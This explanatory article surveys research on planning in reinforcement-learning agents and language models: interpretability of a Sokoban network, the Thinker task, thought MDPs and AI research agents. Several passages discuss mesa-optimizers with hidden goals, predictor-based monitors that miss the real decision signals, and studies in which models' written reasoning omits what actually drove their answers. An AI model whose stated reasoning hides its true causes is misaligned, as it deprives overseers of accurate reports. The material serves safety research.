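Walls produce negative activity that travels back along a route and erases it, so another can grow in its place. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at one wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. If there are two good routes, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger one remains active. Cutting the connections between two such channels left both routes active.

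To test whether the path channels matter, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The number of channels erased therefore doesn't fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the network choose a different move. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the worker's movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that the probes had partly picked up signals that only accompany the plan. Monitoring an agent with a trained predictor carries the same risk, because a predictor can be accurate without using the signals the decision depends on.

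Taufeeque and colleagues' safety motive differs from Chung's. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, they say they want to be able to tell whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They call DRC a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The worry is that such a network's goal may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

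The researchers did find a small difference between DRC's training reward and how the network chooses routes. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't represent how long a route is. The network usually picks the shorter route because that one connects first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two. A picture of the planned route wouldn't have revealed this, since the route looks the same whatever rule selected it. It's debatable whether DRC has a goal in any strong sense, and the slides describe it as having only "sort of a value function".

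Reading a network's activations takes a lot of work, even in a favourable case. The network here has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its activations are laid out like the room, so the researchers knew where to look, but they still couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. Thinker's rollouts still have the advantage of needing no decoding.

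### Is there time to act?

Thinker's rollouts stop after five moves. The predicted value at the end takes account of what might follow, but an observer can't tell from that single number what will go wrong. In Sokoban, five moves are often enough to see a box get stuck. In the Atari experiments each action lasted four frames, so five moves covered about a third of a second of play. That is enough time for a program to react, but a person would need the game to pause. Chung and colleagues also tried a limit of ten moves in Sokoban. The agent learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good.

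DRC's hidden plans reach much further. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that DRC's activations predict its actions about 50 steps in advance, and that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a move. An observer who could decode DRC's plan might therefore get an earlier warning than one who watched Thinker's rollouts.

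Nobody has tested the last step of the argument, in which someone sees a bad plan and stops it. Chung and colleagues leave that to future work, and they warn that a false alarm could lead people to shut down an agent that was about to behave well. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones if harm is rare. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 five-move stretches, and a predictor catches 90% of these but flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 stretches, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

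## Carrying the idea over to language models

A language model that solves a mathematics problem in writing does something like a rollout. It tries a line of argument, checks it and sometimes goes back. Chung, Wenyu Du and Jie Fu tried to train these abilities separately in their 2025 NeurIPS paper, *Thinker: Learning to Think Fast and Slow*.

Like the original Thinker, the *Thinker task* for language models changes the training environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone. The original added imagined moves before every real one, while the Thinker task turns a single question into a conversation of up to four stages, each with its own reward. Any standard RL algorithm can train a model on it. Unlike the original, it has no world model and generates no images.

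In the usual training method, the model writes one long response and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, then makes everything in a successful response more likely, including dead ends and pointless rechecking. Chung and colleagues think this is a likely reason why these models reason at such length. Chung's town of voters had a similar problem, since everyone learned from a result that few of them had influenced.

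### The four stages

The limits below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Stage | What the model has to do | Token limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer | Answer concisely | 1,000 | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| Verification | Say whether the fast answer is right | 6,000 | Weighted, as explained below |
| Slow answer | Find another answer, after a prompt stating that the first was wrong | 6,000 | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
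| Summary | Restate the successful solution briefly | 1,000 | Same answer as the slow stage, plus a term for likely wording |

A reward counts only for the stage that earned it, so a good slow answer gives no credit to a bad fast one.

The verification reward depends on p, the recent share of fast answers that were correct. A correct "Yes" earns 1 − p, a correct "No" earns p, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. If 80% of fast answers are correct, a correct "Yes" earns 0.2 and a correct "No" earns 0.8. A model that always says "Yes" then averages 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and one that always says "No" averages 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.16. A model that checks perfectly averages 0.32. If every correct verdict earned 1 instead, a model could average 0.8 by always saying "Yes" without checking.

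During training, the program knows the right answer and starts the slow stage only if the fast answer was wrong. In use, the program relies on the model's own verdict instead. It ends the conversation if the model says "Yes", and otherwise asks for a slow answer, which becomes final. So if the model mistakenly says "No", the program tells it that a correct answer is wrong, which never happens in training.

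The summary stage runs only in training, after a correct slow answer. It is meant to turn a long solution into a short one that the model can later produce as a fast answer. The reward is 1 if the summary reaches the same answer as the slow stage, plus 0.001 × log P, where P is the probability that the model would write that exact text in reply to the fast prompt. For a correct 400-token summary in which each token has a probability of about 0.74, log P is about −120 and the reward is about 0.88.

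The second term is meant to discourage answers without steps, which would be unlikely replies to the fast prompt. But every extra token lowers log P, and the model sometimes still wrote very short summaries. Chung and colleagues therefore gave no reward to summaries shorter than 300 tokens.

### Results

The main experiments used two models with 1.5 billion parameters and 129,000 mathematics questions. For comparison, Chung and colleagues trained the same models in the usual way, with one response of up to 8,000 tokens. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over eight benchmarks. The last row comes from a preliminary run that they stopped while the model was still improving.

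| Model | Before training | Usual training | Thinker task, fast answer only | Thinker task, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.3 | 45.9 | 37.6 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.7 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 58.9 |

The comparison isn't quite even, because a model that goes through three stages can write 13,000 tokens and gets a second try. But these advantages can't explain the first row, where the fast answer alone beat usual training with an eighth of the token limit.

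The gains were also uneven. For the smaller DeepSeek model, two of the eight benchmarks accounted for about 60% of the average improvement. One of them, GPQA Diamond, is a science test with four options per question. The model scored 25.7% with the usual training, about the same as guessing, and 36.1% with the Thinker task. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the two methods scored almost the same, at 35.4% and 35.6%.

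Removing the summary stage cut the Qwen model's fast accuracy from 26.75% to 24.84%, which fits the idea that the model learns to answer quickly from the summaries. Final accuracy stayed the same, so the slow stage seems to have compensated. All of this evidence comes from small models, and most of it from mathematics. The models trained this way also generally wrote longer responses than models trained with the usual method.

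### Are the stages easier to inspect?

Chung and colleagues claim that the Thinker task improves accuracy, not safety, but its labelled stages also help a reader find where the model's reasoning went wrong. In one of their examples, the model has to multiply a long series of terms and choose among four answers. Its fast answer is a guess of ½. The verification stage correctly rejects this but introduces a new mistake, reasoning that a product of so many fractions below 1 should approach zero. The slow stage repeats that argument and gives 0, when the right answer is 1.

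The later stages also depend on what the earlier ones produced. When the researchers took fast answers from the untrained DeepSeek model and left the other stages to the trained one, final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3%. With fast answers from a model 200 steps into training, accuracy was 49.2%. So the first attempt has to be reasonable, though it doesn't have to be very good.

Other passages seem to contribute nothing to the answer. Another example asks for the perimeter of a hexagonal pool with a path around it, and the fast answer is a negative length. The later stages get it right, but the summary gives the correct formula for the outer hexagon's side, says the relationship is more complex, and then "corrects" the formula to the same formula. The verification stage also grew longer during training, as the model kept rechecking answers it had already found right. Chung and colleagues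 attribute this to the scoring program, which uses only the last verdict and so does not penalize repetition. A reader who took such passages at face value would infer doubt and care that may not have been present.

None of the four rewards depends on whether the written reasons are the real ones. The original Thinker trains its world model by comparing each predicted frame with the frame that followed. Nothing comparable checks a written explanation against the computation that produced the answer. The summary is the easiest stage to read, but it is rewarded for reaching the right answer in likely words, and its prompt asks the model to leave out "internal reasoning". The model also writes the summary only during training.

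Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic measured how far written reasoning can depart from what drives an answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further RL that rewarded only correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. Two of the models in the Thinker task experiments learned from R1's written reasoning, so they may well have the same weakness, although the study didn't test them.

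### Why reinforcement learning produces "thinking"

Thinking earns no reward and changes nothing in the world, so it isn't obvious why RL should encourage it. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) offer a mathematical answer. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of an RL problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. Their *thought MDP* adds a thought state, which influences how the agent acts, and thought actions, which change only the thought state. For a language model, the thought state is the text it has written outside its answer.

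They prove that an optimal agent never thinks, because each thought only delays the reward. Thinking helps an agent that is still learning if a thought can switch it to a better policy it already has. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can expect a return of at most 5 by acting now. If it would expect 6 after changing its thought state, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, and training will reinforce the thought. If it would expect only 5.5, thinking first is worth 4.95 and the agent should act.

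Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten squares and a goal at one end. The agent walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch thought states and then walk to the goal. After four rounds it stops switching when it is close to the goal, and after ten it stops switching altogether.

On this account, RL favours a thought because of what the agent does next, whether or not the thought is accurate. A second experiment makes this more worrying for anyone who wants to read an agent's thoughts, because it shows that ordinary moves can serve the same purpose as thoughts. The agent had practised walking to two opposite corners of a small grid, each with its own code letter, and now had to visit both in order. Agents that could output the letters as thoughts learned fastest. Agents without the letters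 learned more slowly, but they still learned, because a few steps towards a corner were enough to trigger the habit of continuing to it.

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the condition for thinking to emerge by asking 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written into the prompt. The partial sums raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 5% to 96%, and every other model improved too. But the researchers supplied correct partial sums that left a single addition to do, so the test shows only that models can use good intermediate text, not that they write it.

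Hanna and Corrado also point out that the original Thinker's agent learns how to think but not when, because its planning stages are fixed. The Thinker task partly addresses this, since the model's own verdict determines whether it gives a slow answer.

### AI agents that study planning

Chung's later paper with Du, *The Station* (2025), describes a text-based world in which language-model agents run experiments, write to each other and publish papers for later agents to read. One group had to design a network that plays Sokoban without a world model. Its best design solved 94.9% of levels, about as many as Thinker and a few more than DRC. It trained in 45 minutes, while Thinker needed days. The agents hadn't been given DRC's design, but they arrived at a similar one, with four rounds of internal computation per move.

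That result weakens the practical case for Thinker in Sokoban, because a network that displays no plans now does as well in far less time. We can't tell from the solve rate whether the new network plans as DRC does.

The Station also provides an example of how readable reasoning can mislead. In a run with no assigned task, five agents noticed that the same action used different numbers of tokens at different times. The number varied with the length of other agents' messages. The agents concluded that the Station was alive and had a metabolism, and they agreed that only one of them at a time would do anything substantial. Token use fell because there were fewer messages, but the agents took this as confirmation of their theory. Anyone who trusted the explanations in their public dialogues would get the cause wrong.

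AI research agents could still make hidden plans easier to find. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave six agents the game Sokoban and a network trained to play it, and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided the main findings of the DRC planning study, which Chung co-wrote, into 11 parts, and counted how many the agents recovered with supporting evidence in their reports.

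Recovery averaged 8.33 of 11, or 76%, over three runs, while two rival research systems recovered between 6% and 19%. The agents recovered nearly all the findings about what a probe can read from the network, but only about 60% of those about how the network builds its plans and how to alter them. They missed DRC's bidirectional search. When Du and Chung removed two mechanisms that discouraged the agents from dropping a difficult topic, recovery fell to 58%.

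The agents' judgement was poorer than their technique. One of the DRC study's authors rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that went beyond the study's findings. He or she gave three-quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details.

A language model graded the reports, and its verdicts matched that author's on 64 of 66 points. A bigger concern is that some of the models may have been trained on the DRC study, which came out in April 2025, before their training data ended. Du and Chung reply that the rival systems, and models asked directly, failed to recover most of the findings. The agents also had help because they were asked to look for plans. Someone checking an unfamiliar network for hidden planning might not know what to look for.
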